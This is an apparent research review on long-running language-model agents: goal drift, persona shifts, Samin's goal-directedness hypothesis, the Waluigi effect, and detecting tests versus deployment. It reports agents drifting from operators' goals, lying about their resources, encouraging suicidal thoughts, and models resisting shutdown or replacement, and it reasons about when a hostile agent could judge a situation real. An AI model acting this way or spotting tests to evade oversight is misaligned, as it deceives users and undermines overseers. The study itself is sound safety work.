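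The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a smaller model from each of the same two companies, with 20 random variations of the simulation. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores, where higher means more drift, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. With the profit goal, the two larger models drifted more than the smaller ones, scoring above 0.9. Pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example in an email about the needs of pension funds. A stronger prompt, with the goal described as the agent's "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

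The task was harder in another version, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its environmental goal, then recognise when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 simulations, even after 64 steps and about 90,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, though, it kept most of the profitable stocks that it should have sold. The other models also tended to drift more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong things.

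To find the cause, Arike and colleagues changed the text of the profit-seeking phase:

- They replaced it with one token repeated to the same length. Most of the models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explains little.
- They kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's actions with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these meaningless examples.
- They emptied the context and kept only the instructions and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the earlier phase.

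The agents seem to have copied their own earlier behavior. Arike and colleagues call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. But the result with the empty context matters for the argument from short runs, because a reset removes the habits that were pulling an agent away from its instructions, along with what it knew about its plan. Short runs may therefore make an agent more faithful to its goal if each new run is given that goal again.

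Newer models hold to their goals much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the profit goal to several 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of these showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini generally continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason before they act resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt.

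The models often identified the goal correctly. In the switching test, most of them put new money into the right stocks after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but left the old holdings alone. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the environmental one after 15 steps. Qwen and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. An agent that ignores a new instruction because of its own earlier actions does hold to one goal, but this is a problem if its operator wants to change that goal.

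Drift isn't always a change for the worse. Menon and colleagues also had models prioritize patients in an emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. In the simulation, patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed the models to treat the sickest first. A model that gave in got a worse score, although many people would approve of what it did. Most of the models kept to their instructions and recovered better from another model's drift than in the trading test. Menon and colleagues suggest this was mainly because the task was simpler, but mention the models' own values as another possible reason.

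How far an agent drifts also depends on whether anything corrects it. The conversations in *Drift No More?* (2025) drifted up to a certain level and then stayed there, and reminders of the goal lowered that level. A simple model shows why a longer conversation needn't mean more drift: dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − c·dₜ + p, where d is the amount of drift, p is what each turn adds and c is the share of existing drift that the agent corrects. With invented values of p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, drift levels off at p/c = 0.2. If c is zero, drift keeps growing, reaching 0.2 after ten turns and 1 after fifty. When drift does level off, a reminder that halves p also halves the final level.

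In all of these experiments, the goal came from text. A goal trained into the weights may be steadier, because the weights affect every token the model produces. Some of the drift in the trading firm may have been a return to the trained Assistant's values, which would explain why appeals to helpfulness worked so well. This can't explain all of the drift, since models also drifted from low emissions to profit. But if it explains some of it, a hostile character created by a prompt would tend to lose its goal over a long run, while a hostile goal from training would tend to come back.

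### When the character changes

If a simulated agent's character changes during a run, its goal could change too. *The Assistant Axis* measured such changes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by tracking how Assistant-like their internal activity was. Other models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each lasting up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved much further from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI.

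This movement depended mainly on what the user had just written. The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. So changes of character don't seem to build up as errors do. If the user goes back to asking about code, the Assistant character will probably return. A working agent mostly reads program output and technical requests, so its character may be fairly stable, although 15 turns is a very short test of this.

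The researchers also artificially pushed the models away from the Assistant. At the extreme, the models often became mystical or theatrical, unlike the goal-directed planner that some people expect long runs to favour. The characters least like the Assistant included bards, ghosts and hermits. The change can still be harmful. In the conversation with a distressed simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

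A developer who controls the model can limit such changes while it runs. The researchers used a method called activation capping, which replaces the internal state h of a layer with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where v is the direction of the axis and τ is a threshold. If the state is already Assistant-like enough, the formula leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it moves the state up to the threshold. On prompts that tried to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability. The same method could presumably stabilise a character intended for harmful purposes.

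### Longer simulations

These experiments end after a few dozen steps at most, or around 100,000 tokens. In Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for far longer. Menon and colleagues cite it as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in deployments of more than 20 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window twenty times. Performance also varied a lot between models.

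*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Emergence AI, ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The towns differed only in the model behind the agents. The agents could vote on laws, trade, write blog posts and attack each other, and they died if they ran out of energy. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. The agents kept diaries, a record of events and notes on their relationships, so they didn't depend on a single context window.

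The table combines these results with figures from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune. Crimes here are successful thefts, punches and acts of arson.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, after seven days | 2 |
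| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |

Much of the difference between the towns seems to come from the models and to have been there from the start, although Akkil and colleagues present the towns as a way to study drift over long periods. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly steady rate for the whole 15 days. The rate should have risen if the agents had started out law-abiding and drifted into crime. The GPT-5-mini agents forgot to prioritise their own survival, according to Angelo, but they didn't take up a new goal either.

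The mixed town provides the best evidence of drift, because some agents there behaved differently from agents with the same model elsewhere. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves, but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations among themselves, but the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbours can make an agent's behaviour worse as well as better. The drop for Grok is large enough to take seriously, but three violations are very weak evidence that neighbours made the Claude agents worse.

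A count of crimes can also miss other kinds of broken promises. Agents in the all-Claude town followed the rule against theft for 15 days but broke the rule against lying. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent there told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when it still had some. No other town had as many confirmed cases of deception.

Some projects in the mixed town lasted for days. On day 12, a Claude agent called Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, referred to four earlier papers by the town's agents, and made four predictions to check later. But not every long project made sense. The survivors spent several days preparing to welcome a new member called Lux. The town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, and the agents wrote a welcome protocol and an open letter, but Lux never appeared.

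All of this is a company's account of its own product. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the outcomes were similar in kind, but they report detailed numbers from only one run of each. They used cheaper models and released the prompts and logs, so others can examine the results. They call the 15 days real time in one place and simulated time in another, though the town's clock followed New York's. Other projects have lasted more calendar days. According to the magazine Shaastra, AI Village, another project with autonomous agents, had been running for 435 days, in sessions of four hours.

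### Is it the same agent throughout?

Some researchers doubt that such a run contains a single agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents lack the stable identity we expect of an ordinary agent. They distinguish continuity (staying the same agent within one session) from persistence (staying the same agent across sessions). They doubt both because the model stores nothing between calls, picks its words partly at random, and can respond very differently to small changes in wording. Adding the earlier conversation to the input helps, but the agent's apparent persistence then depends on whoever selects and summarises that text.

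Chalmers avoids part of this problem by identifying the agent with the conversation thread instead of the model. The thread has a state that lasts from call to call. Perrier and Bennett could reply that a thread is a weak basis for identity if someone can cut it, rearrange it or continue it in two different ways. They want developers to measure an agent's stability before, during and after deployment, which seems sensible on either view.

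The takeover experiments show that a drifted goal can survive a change of model, as it did when Qwen took over from GPT-4o mini. But the original goal came back when GPT-5.1 took over the same record, so the record alone doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues.

An agent also needs more than a goal and a record to carry out a plan. Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can persist: the conversation, the memory of past events, a task record from which work can resume, a learned skill, and the authority to act. An agent could keep its goal, its character and a complete record of its plan, and still be unable to continue because its password had expired.

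## Do long runs favour characters that are more goal-directed?

The changes of character described so far had no consistent direction. Mikhail Samin suggested that they might have one if a capable enough model ran for long enough. In *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, he argued that the text might end up coming from a single, extremely goal-directed agent, even if the run began with a prompt about kind scientists helping with research. In his view, generating one token after another would select for this agent without anyone asking for it.

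### Samin's hypothesis

As long as several characters fit the text, each of them, or even a part of one character's mind, has some influence on which token the program draws. If a character's influence on one token makes similar characters fit the text better, those characters will have slightly more influence on the next token.

Samin asks the reader to imagine being such a character, in one of many rooms that each have a microphone. A process picks one word spoken in these rooms, favouring the loud ones, and creates a new set of rooms to fit that word. A character who understood this would move closer to the microphone and choose words that bring back someone like itself in the new rooms.

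For example, a character could announce that the next two thousand pages are its inner monologue, which would make the model more likely to keep writing as that character instead of changing the scene. It could also shout that an intelligence-boosting hat has appeared, and later text might treat the character as smarter. Characters might do such things by accident at first. But each accident makes it more plausible that the text is about someone who does them on purpose, so the model gives more weight to characters that have goals and understand their situation. Samin thinks this could continue until one agent controls the output. That agent would be so different from the original scientists that the scientists' good intentions probably wouldn't influence its goals.

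Samin wrote that he was "not confident in the intuitions" and unsure how realistic the threat was, although some researchers had told him it seemed plausible or likely. He also described reasons the threat might not arise. Models may be unable to simulate characters smarter than people. The text may become too clever to pass as human writing, and the model may not infer a smarter author from it. The characters' intelligence may also rise and fall without any character gaining enough control.

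### Why an ideal predictor would not drift

Samin conceded that his argument doesn't work in the same way if the predictor is ideal and the program draws each token with exactly the probability the predictor assigns. An ideal predictor gives every possible source of the text its correct probability. Suppose it gives a scheming character A a probability of 0.1 and a harmless character H a probability of 0.9. A would write the word x next with probability 0.2, and H with probability 0.5.

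| Next word | How often it appears | Probability of A afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 47% | 0.02 / 0.47 = 0.043 |
| Any other word | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53% | 0.08 / 0.53 = 0.151 |

Either word changes the predictor's belief, but the average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by how often each word occurs, is still 0.1. This holds for any vocabulary. The average belief in A after the next word w is Σ P(w) · P(A | w), which equals P(A) · Σ P(w | A), and the last sum is 1 because A has to write some word.

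A can choose words that make it easier to recognise, but this doesn't make it more likely on average. Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.1 and says a password 90% of the time, while H never says it. If the password appears, the predictor's probability of A rises to 1. But it appears in only 9% of cases, and in the other 91% the probability of A falls to 0.011, so the average remains 0.1.

Over a long run, the predictor will come to assign nearly all its probability to one of the two characters, as long as they keep writing differently. That character will be A in a tenth of runs and H in the rest, which matches the probabilities the predictor assigned at the start.

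An ideal predictor can still write about characters who become more ambitious. If the text looks like a novel about an honest clerk who becomes a dictator, the predictor will give ambitious behaviour a higher probability on page 300 than on page 1. Samin also notes that a simulated world can contain natural selection, or someone who builds a powerful AI. The calculation shows only that generating text does not itself make such characters more likely.

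### Why real systems differ from the ideal

Real models have limited capacity, so they rely on heuristics that work well on average but err in consistent directions. During training on human text, an error affects only one prediction because the next one is based on human text again, but when the model generates text, the error becomes part of its input. For example, a model that slightly overestimates how often people use exclamation marks will write a few too many. Those extra marks make the author seem more excitable, so the model will write even more.

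Even a tiny bias could matter over a long run. If it multiplied the odds of A against H by 1.01 per token on average, odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 21 to 1 after 1,000 tokens. If it multiplied them by 0.99, A would practically disappear.

Operators also change how the program draws tokens. A setting called temperature, when it is below 1, makes the most likely tokens even likelier. If x has only one alternative in the example above, a temperature of about 0.14 reduces x's share from 47% to 30%, and the average probability of A after one word rises from 0.1 to about 0.118. If x instead has five equally likely alternatives, each of which points to A as strongly as before, then x is the most likely single word. A temperature of 0.5 raises its share to 80%, and the average probability of A falls to about 0.065. Lowering the temperature can therefore favour either character, depending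 on how many ways there are to say the same thing.

Reinforcement learning takes the model further from pure prediction. If the training rewards finishing long tasks, the model may well produce goal-directed text from the start of every run, without any selection during the run. The training could also reduce the drift that Samin describes, because the model generates its own text during training and attempts that wander from the task score badly.

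Tools and users add text that the model didn't generate. A user might keep replying to a character that claims to be a trapped mind, and stop talking to a dull one. A compiler's feedback depends only on whether the code works, which favours competent characters whatever their long-term goals. Real systems therefore differ from the ideal predictor, but we can't tell from this whether they drift towards agency, away from it, or in some unrelated direction.

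### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to get the opposite trait out of it. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Suppose a prompt presents a chatbot called Bob who hates croissants. The prompt fits a Bob who really hates them, but it also fits one who secretly loves them and is hiding this from a tyrannical breakfast police.

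The post gives three reasons to expect the hidden opposite. Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them. Once a description specifies a complicated set of traits, reversing them takes very little extra information. Heroes in stories also often have an opponent with the opposite qualities.

The post then conjectures that long conversations end with the opposite character, or waluigi. If Bob praises croissants even once, that rules out the sincere Bob for good. But no line can rule out the waluigi, because it would also criticise croissants while pretending to be sincere. The post argues that training on human ratings won't solve this, since a waluigi that pretends well gets the same ratings as a sincere character.

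A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* calls the argument suspect and doubts that it would apply to an ideal reasoner. The commenter compares a program that writes random zeros and ones with a program that writes only zeros. A one permanently rules out the all-zeros program, but no number of zeros completely rules out the random program. By the post's reasoning, every run should end with the random program. But if an ideal predictor starts with even odds, half of its runs will contain only zeros. Each zero makes the all-zeros program more likely, and after ten zeros its probability is 99.9%.

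The same applies to Bob. If the waluigi starts with a probability of 10%, an ideal predictor will end up simulating it in at most 10% of runs, even though each switch to it is permanent. The post's conclusion that long runs nearly always end with the waluigi requires an additional bias towards it.

Switches may not be permanent in real models either. Polite people are sometimes rude and then apologise, and plenty of fictional villains reform. The measurements of persona drift described earlier also suggest that a model's character depends mostly on the latest message. The post's main evidence is a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. But this was a list of examples of Bing behaving badly, so we can't tell from it how often the chatbot recovered in conversations that people didn't share.

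### What models drift towards when left alone

If long runs favour goal-directed characters, conversations between models with no human should show it. The available studies use models with a trained assistant character, mostly for a few dozen turns. Samin's hypothesis is about models that can write convincingly as smarter-than-human characters, perhaps for much longer, so these studies can't refute it. They can show whether drift builds up and where it leads.

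The best-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and behavior. When two copies of the model talked freely, their conversations consistently turned to consciousness and then to spiritual or mystical themes. Their messages could end up as a few words surrounded by spiral emojis, and one transcript contained 2,725 of them. Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss. Anthropic says it never intentionally trained the model to do this.

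This also happened when the model had a task. In automated safety tests that gave the model specific and sometimes harmful roles, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns. In one test, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, Claude began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers, cryptocurrency laundering and kill switches. By the end it was writing about a gateless gate and a wordless word. The run began with a goal-directed character and lost it, which is almost the opposite of what Samin feared.

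The end state depends partly on the models having to keep talking. According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, models that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically had not reached the spiritual phase.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed an explanation for the attractor. *The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum* summarises it as a slight hippie bias that two copies of Claude reflect back at each other until it dominates. Samin describes the same kind of build-up, but here the model's existing bias gets stronger without any character having to understand the process or try to exploit it. If this explanation is right, a long run will favour goal-directed characters only when the model is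 already biased towards them.

Later models tend to talk about other things. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* and *Section 7*, two pages from an independent summary of Anthropic's tests, report what several Claude models discussed with copies of themselves. Each model had 200 of these conversations, which lasted 30 turns and started from an instruction to act freely.

| Model | Most common subject | Share of conversations |
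| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

According to *Overview*, another page of the summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude. This is not the drift that Samin predicted, even though Mythos Preview is the most capable of these models and should be the most likely to show that drift if capability alone produced it.

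In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics using models from several companies, first between copies of the same model and then between different models. They measured how far apart replies were by converting each one into numbers that represent its content and style. In the debates between copies, replies started out similar across models but ended up different for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself, Nemotron became intensely agreeable, and Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the topics, and the models did not consistently become more extreme.

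The debates between different models come closest to the competition between characters that Samin imagined. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual end state, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27. Haiku also moved every partner further than the partner moved it, although the difference was tiny against Qwen 3.5. So some characters spread at the expense of others. But the habit Haiku spread was commenting on the conversation, which is at most a weak sign of awareness. The study didn't measure whether any model formed goals or plans.

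Agents that work alone can be very goal-directed, but this doesn't seem to require a long run. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents based on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles and could store memories and send messages to an operator. The GPT-5 and o3 agents gave themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent chose to study ant colonies, invented a search algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and looked for bugs. The three Claude Opus 4.1 agents all turned to philosophy. These differences mostly appeared near the start, so they come more from the models than from any selection during the run. None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities.

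A much longer experiment did find a shift towards more independent activity. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access, long-term memory and a budget for their own computing costs. The agents mostly reacted to people's messages at first, but later a growing share of their messages on Discord was spontaneous. This increase came after the researchers had changed the agents' instructions by removing a description of each agent as a personal assistant and a clause against having independent goals, and by telling the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers think this change plausibly caused much of the shift and say they can't separate its effect from emergent behavior.

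The way the researchers counted messages may also have raised the share counted as spontaneous. A message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written anything in the previous 15 minutes, which is more likely when a channel is quiet. From 9 May, when the researchers began paying each agent's costs up to a fixed daily limit, the total number of messages fell while the spontaneous share stayed high.

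The agents didn't become good at pursuing their own survival either. None earned enough to cover its costs, and the first income any of them earned independently was $5 from a book of essays. Masumori and colleagues observed that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems it would have to solve to keep itself going.

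## What would the agent have to know about its situation?

An agent that plans on its own initiative for what happens after its run needs to know things about itself that ordinary tasks rarely require. An agent fixing a bug has to understand the code, but it doesn't need to know whether anyone will run the agent again. Researchers call this kind of knowledge *situational awareness*, which covers a model's knowledge of what it is, how people are using it and what its present circumstances are, as well as its use of that knowledge. An agent that keeps notes because its operator told it to needs little of this knowledge, since the operator has already thought about what the next run will need.

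### Six things to know

| The agent must know | From training data | From the prompt | By investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That a model produces it | Yes, in general terms | Usually, unless the prompt assigns a human role | Rarely necessary |
| Whether it is in a test, in training or in real use | Only what tests tend to look like | Claims that may be false, and clues in the style | Checking whether dates, servers and people seem real |
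| When and why its run will end | Typical limits, perhaps out of date | A deadline or token count, if the program supplies one | Reading a clock, or the program that calls the model |
| What will remain afterwards | How such systems usually work | Any mention of memory or a notes folder | Leaving a file for a later run to find |
| Whether other runs of the model exist | Yes, for any popular model, but not where they are | Sometimes, if agents work in a team | Looking for shared files, logs or messages |
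| Which actions reach the outside world | What an email tool normally does | Descriptions of the tools | Trying an action and watching for effects |

A short run mainly limits how much the agent can investigate its situation, because investigating takes steps and sometimes more than one run. An agent can write a file to test whether files survive between runs, but it can only check the result in a later run, and it has to understand then what the file was for. Sending an email would show whether the agent's messages reach real people, but a real person who received it might report it.

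The agent can't discover some of these facts. For example, a user may not have decided yet when to leave. And because users can regenerate a reply, the agent can't tell from its text whether it is writing the first version of an answer or a later one.

### What the model knows and the character doesn't

A character can't necessarily use everything in the weights. Suppose a user asks a model to play a lighthouse keeper in 1910. The weights contain a lot of information about language models, but the keeper has never heard of them, so a model that plays him well will keep this information out of his speech and plans. He will trim the lamp if he expects a storm, but he won't leave a note for the model's next run, because he doesn't know there are runs.

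Shanahan and colleagues give a milder example. A model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which can't look up the date, might say that France are the current champions. A knowledgeable, helpful person wouldn't say this in 2023, but we should expect it from a simulator playing such a person from the standpoint of 2018.

The separation between model and character can break down. The model that writes the keeper's lines has also learned from stories in which someone discovers that his world is a simulation, and if a user shows the keeper enough anachronisms, the model may well write that kind of story. The separation is much smaller for the Assistant from the start, because developers usually train models to write it as an AI that knows it is an AI.

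The network could also respond to a fact that the character never considers. It might distinguish tests from real use and write a more cautious Assistant in tests, even if the Assistant's reasoning never mentions testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters contain the information needed to make this distinction. A linear classifier applied to their internal states could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. This result doesn't show that the models use the distinction.

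### Can models tell a test from real use?

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. One of its seven components includes short excerpts that the model must classify as coming from a test or from deployment. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark for this ability alone, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model was still worse than a simple human baseline.

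In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models closed questions about them, such as whether an end user or an evaluator would probably receive the output. For each model, they used the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a sample. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

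Some of this apparent skill has nothing to do with testing. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. In an experiment with six models, the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the answers. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. On two benchmarks made of realistic work, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about their motivation, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable for a real programming problem that someone has turned into a benchmark.

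Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't make it certain of that either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt said they were deployed still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. With an empty system prompt, the probabilities were about as high or higher.

How useful such imperfect recognition is to an agent depends on how common tests are. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real runs for tests, which corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.88. If one run in a hundred is a test, only 0.25% of the runs the agent judges to be real are tests.

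But an agent looking for a chance to gain power would not be in an average run. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes clues in the test environment from clues in the task itself. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could therefore reasonably suspect a test, even if the files look realistic.

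| Share of such opportunities that are tests | Chance that one which looks real is a test |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.7% |

In the first row, an agent that acted whenever the situation looked real would usually be acting in a test. This protection weakens as companies give agents more high-stakes work, even if the agents get no better at recognising tests.

### Saying so and acting on it

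Li and colleagues asked their models outright, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. Other researchers count how often a model mentions being tested without being asked. In an experimental OpenAI training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports a rise from 20% to 80% during training. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which model was more aware.

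A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models without a reasoning phase mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developer compared how often the model mentioned being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). This is a reason to think the tests were realistic, but, as the report warns, it doesn't rule out that Beam recognised tests without saying so.

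*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) adds two measures that don't depend on the model announcing that it is in an alignment test. The researchers used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to judge whether the model's own transcripts looked like tests, and they counted "metagaming", which is roughly reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored. On all three measures, simulated deployments stayed within 2.6 times the rate in real traffic, while traditional tests scored much higher. Imitating real use better seems to remove many of the clues that a model is being tested, though perhaps not those that come from the task itself.

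There is also evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Li and colleagues cite several studies, along with Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which researchers altered internal activity related to test awareness and safety-relevant behavior changed as a result. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them, so some of the good behavior in those tests depended on the model recognizing them. But a model that thinks it is in a simulation may instead break rules because it expects no real consequences.

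*Xeno-Interpretability* adds that an agent's ability to notice a test and its tendency to change its behavior in response can vary partly independently. A hostile agent would have to do both and also avoid mentioning the test in any reasoning that people read. A high score for telling test transcripts from others shows only that an agent can notice a test.

### Can an agent tell how much time it has left?

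A language model has no built-in clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model could estimate how long it has been writing from the length of its text, if it knew its writing speed. It can't use this method to estimate how long a user waited before replying.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models connect a reply's length with time by showing six of them 300 pairs of conversations and asking which reply had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added timestamps indicating that the longer reply had taken less time. The two models trained to reason step by step followed the timestamps in at least 98% of cases, but one of the small models did so in only 27%.

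Models are much worse at timing their own work. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o, as though the estimates were for a person doing the work. On 11 pairs where the task that sounded harder took less time, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. In tasks with many steps and tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o's estimates afterwards were 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

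An agent with a command line can easily look up the time, but acting sensibly on it is harder. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer with a limit of four, five or six minutes. The program deducted time for each message at 150 words per minute. Both agents knew the limit and this rule, so they could have estimated the time left by counting words.

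| What limited the negotiation | Deals reached |
| --- | --- |
| Time, stated once at the start | 4% |
| Time, with the seconds remaining shown at every turn | 32% |
| Number of turns | 98% to 100% |

The agents knew how to reach a deal. Showing them the remaining time helped a lot, but they still missed most deadlines. In follow-up experiments, a message that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than the countdown, which suggests that part of their difficulty was using the information. Agents have a similar problem with pauses between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for the time that had passed, so they relied on outdated results or looked up information they already had. An agent that resumed a plan after a month could make the same mistake.

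The end of a run may depend on tokens instead of minutes. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can handle a token budget. The agent sees how many turns it has taken, how many tokens each turn used and the total it may use. It then has to estimate how many more tokens it needs, or answer "impossible".

Some models already receive or track this information in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Key improvements over Sonnet 4*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks its token use throughout a conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that at Cognition, which makes a programming agent, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

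Cognition solved the problem by switching on a one-million-token window but limiting use to 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as though it had plenty of room. The agent was acting on a belief about when its run would end, and the operator could change that belief with a setting.

### What would count as persisting?

An agent that knew exactly when its run would end would still need some idea of what it is, to know what it would lose. If it is the conversation, as Chalmers suggests, it survives as long as someone can continue the record. If it is the character, any run with the same personality and values might count as the same agent, even without shared memories. If it is the weights, it survives the end of every run, until the developer deletes or changes them. If it is the wider system of a model with its tools and memory, it can outlast thousands of calls and perhaps a change of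 model.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested what happens when a model learns one such answer. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions of "I": the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal, or the model's preferences. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. A training example could explain that the model ends when its weights no longer exist, but not that this would be bad.

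They then gave the models hypothetical choices, sampling most combinations of model and scenario 64 times. The first column of results shows how many percentage points more often the trained models rejected a proposal to end whatever they had learned to call "I". The other columns show the share of answers, averaged over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejecting its end | An identical deployment "is me" | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves making a copy of itself |
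| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | – | Under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 45% |

The models that identified with the running process objected to being replaced, even by an exact duplicate, because their own process would still end. The other trained models mostly accepted a duplicate, but their approval of an unrelated replacement was much lower, between 13% and 52%. They were also more willing to have themselves copied, although the copy served no purpose in the task.

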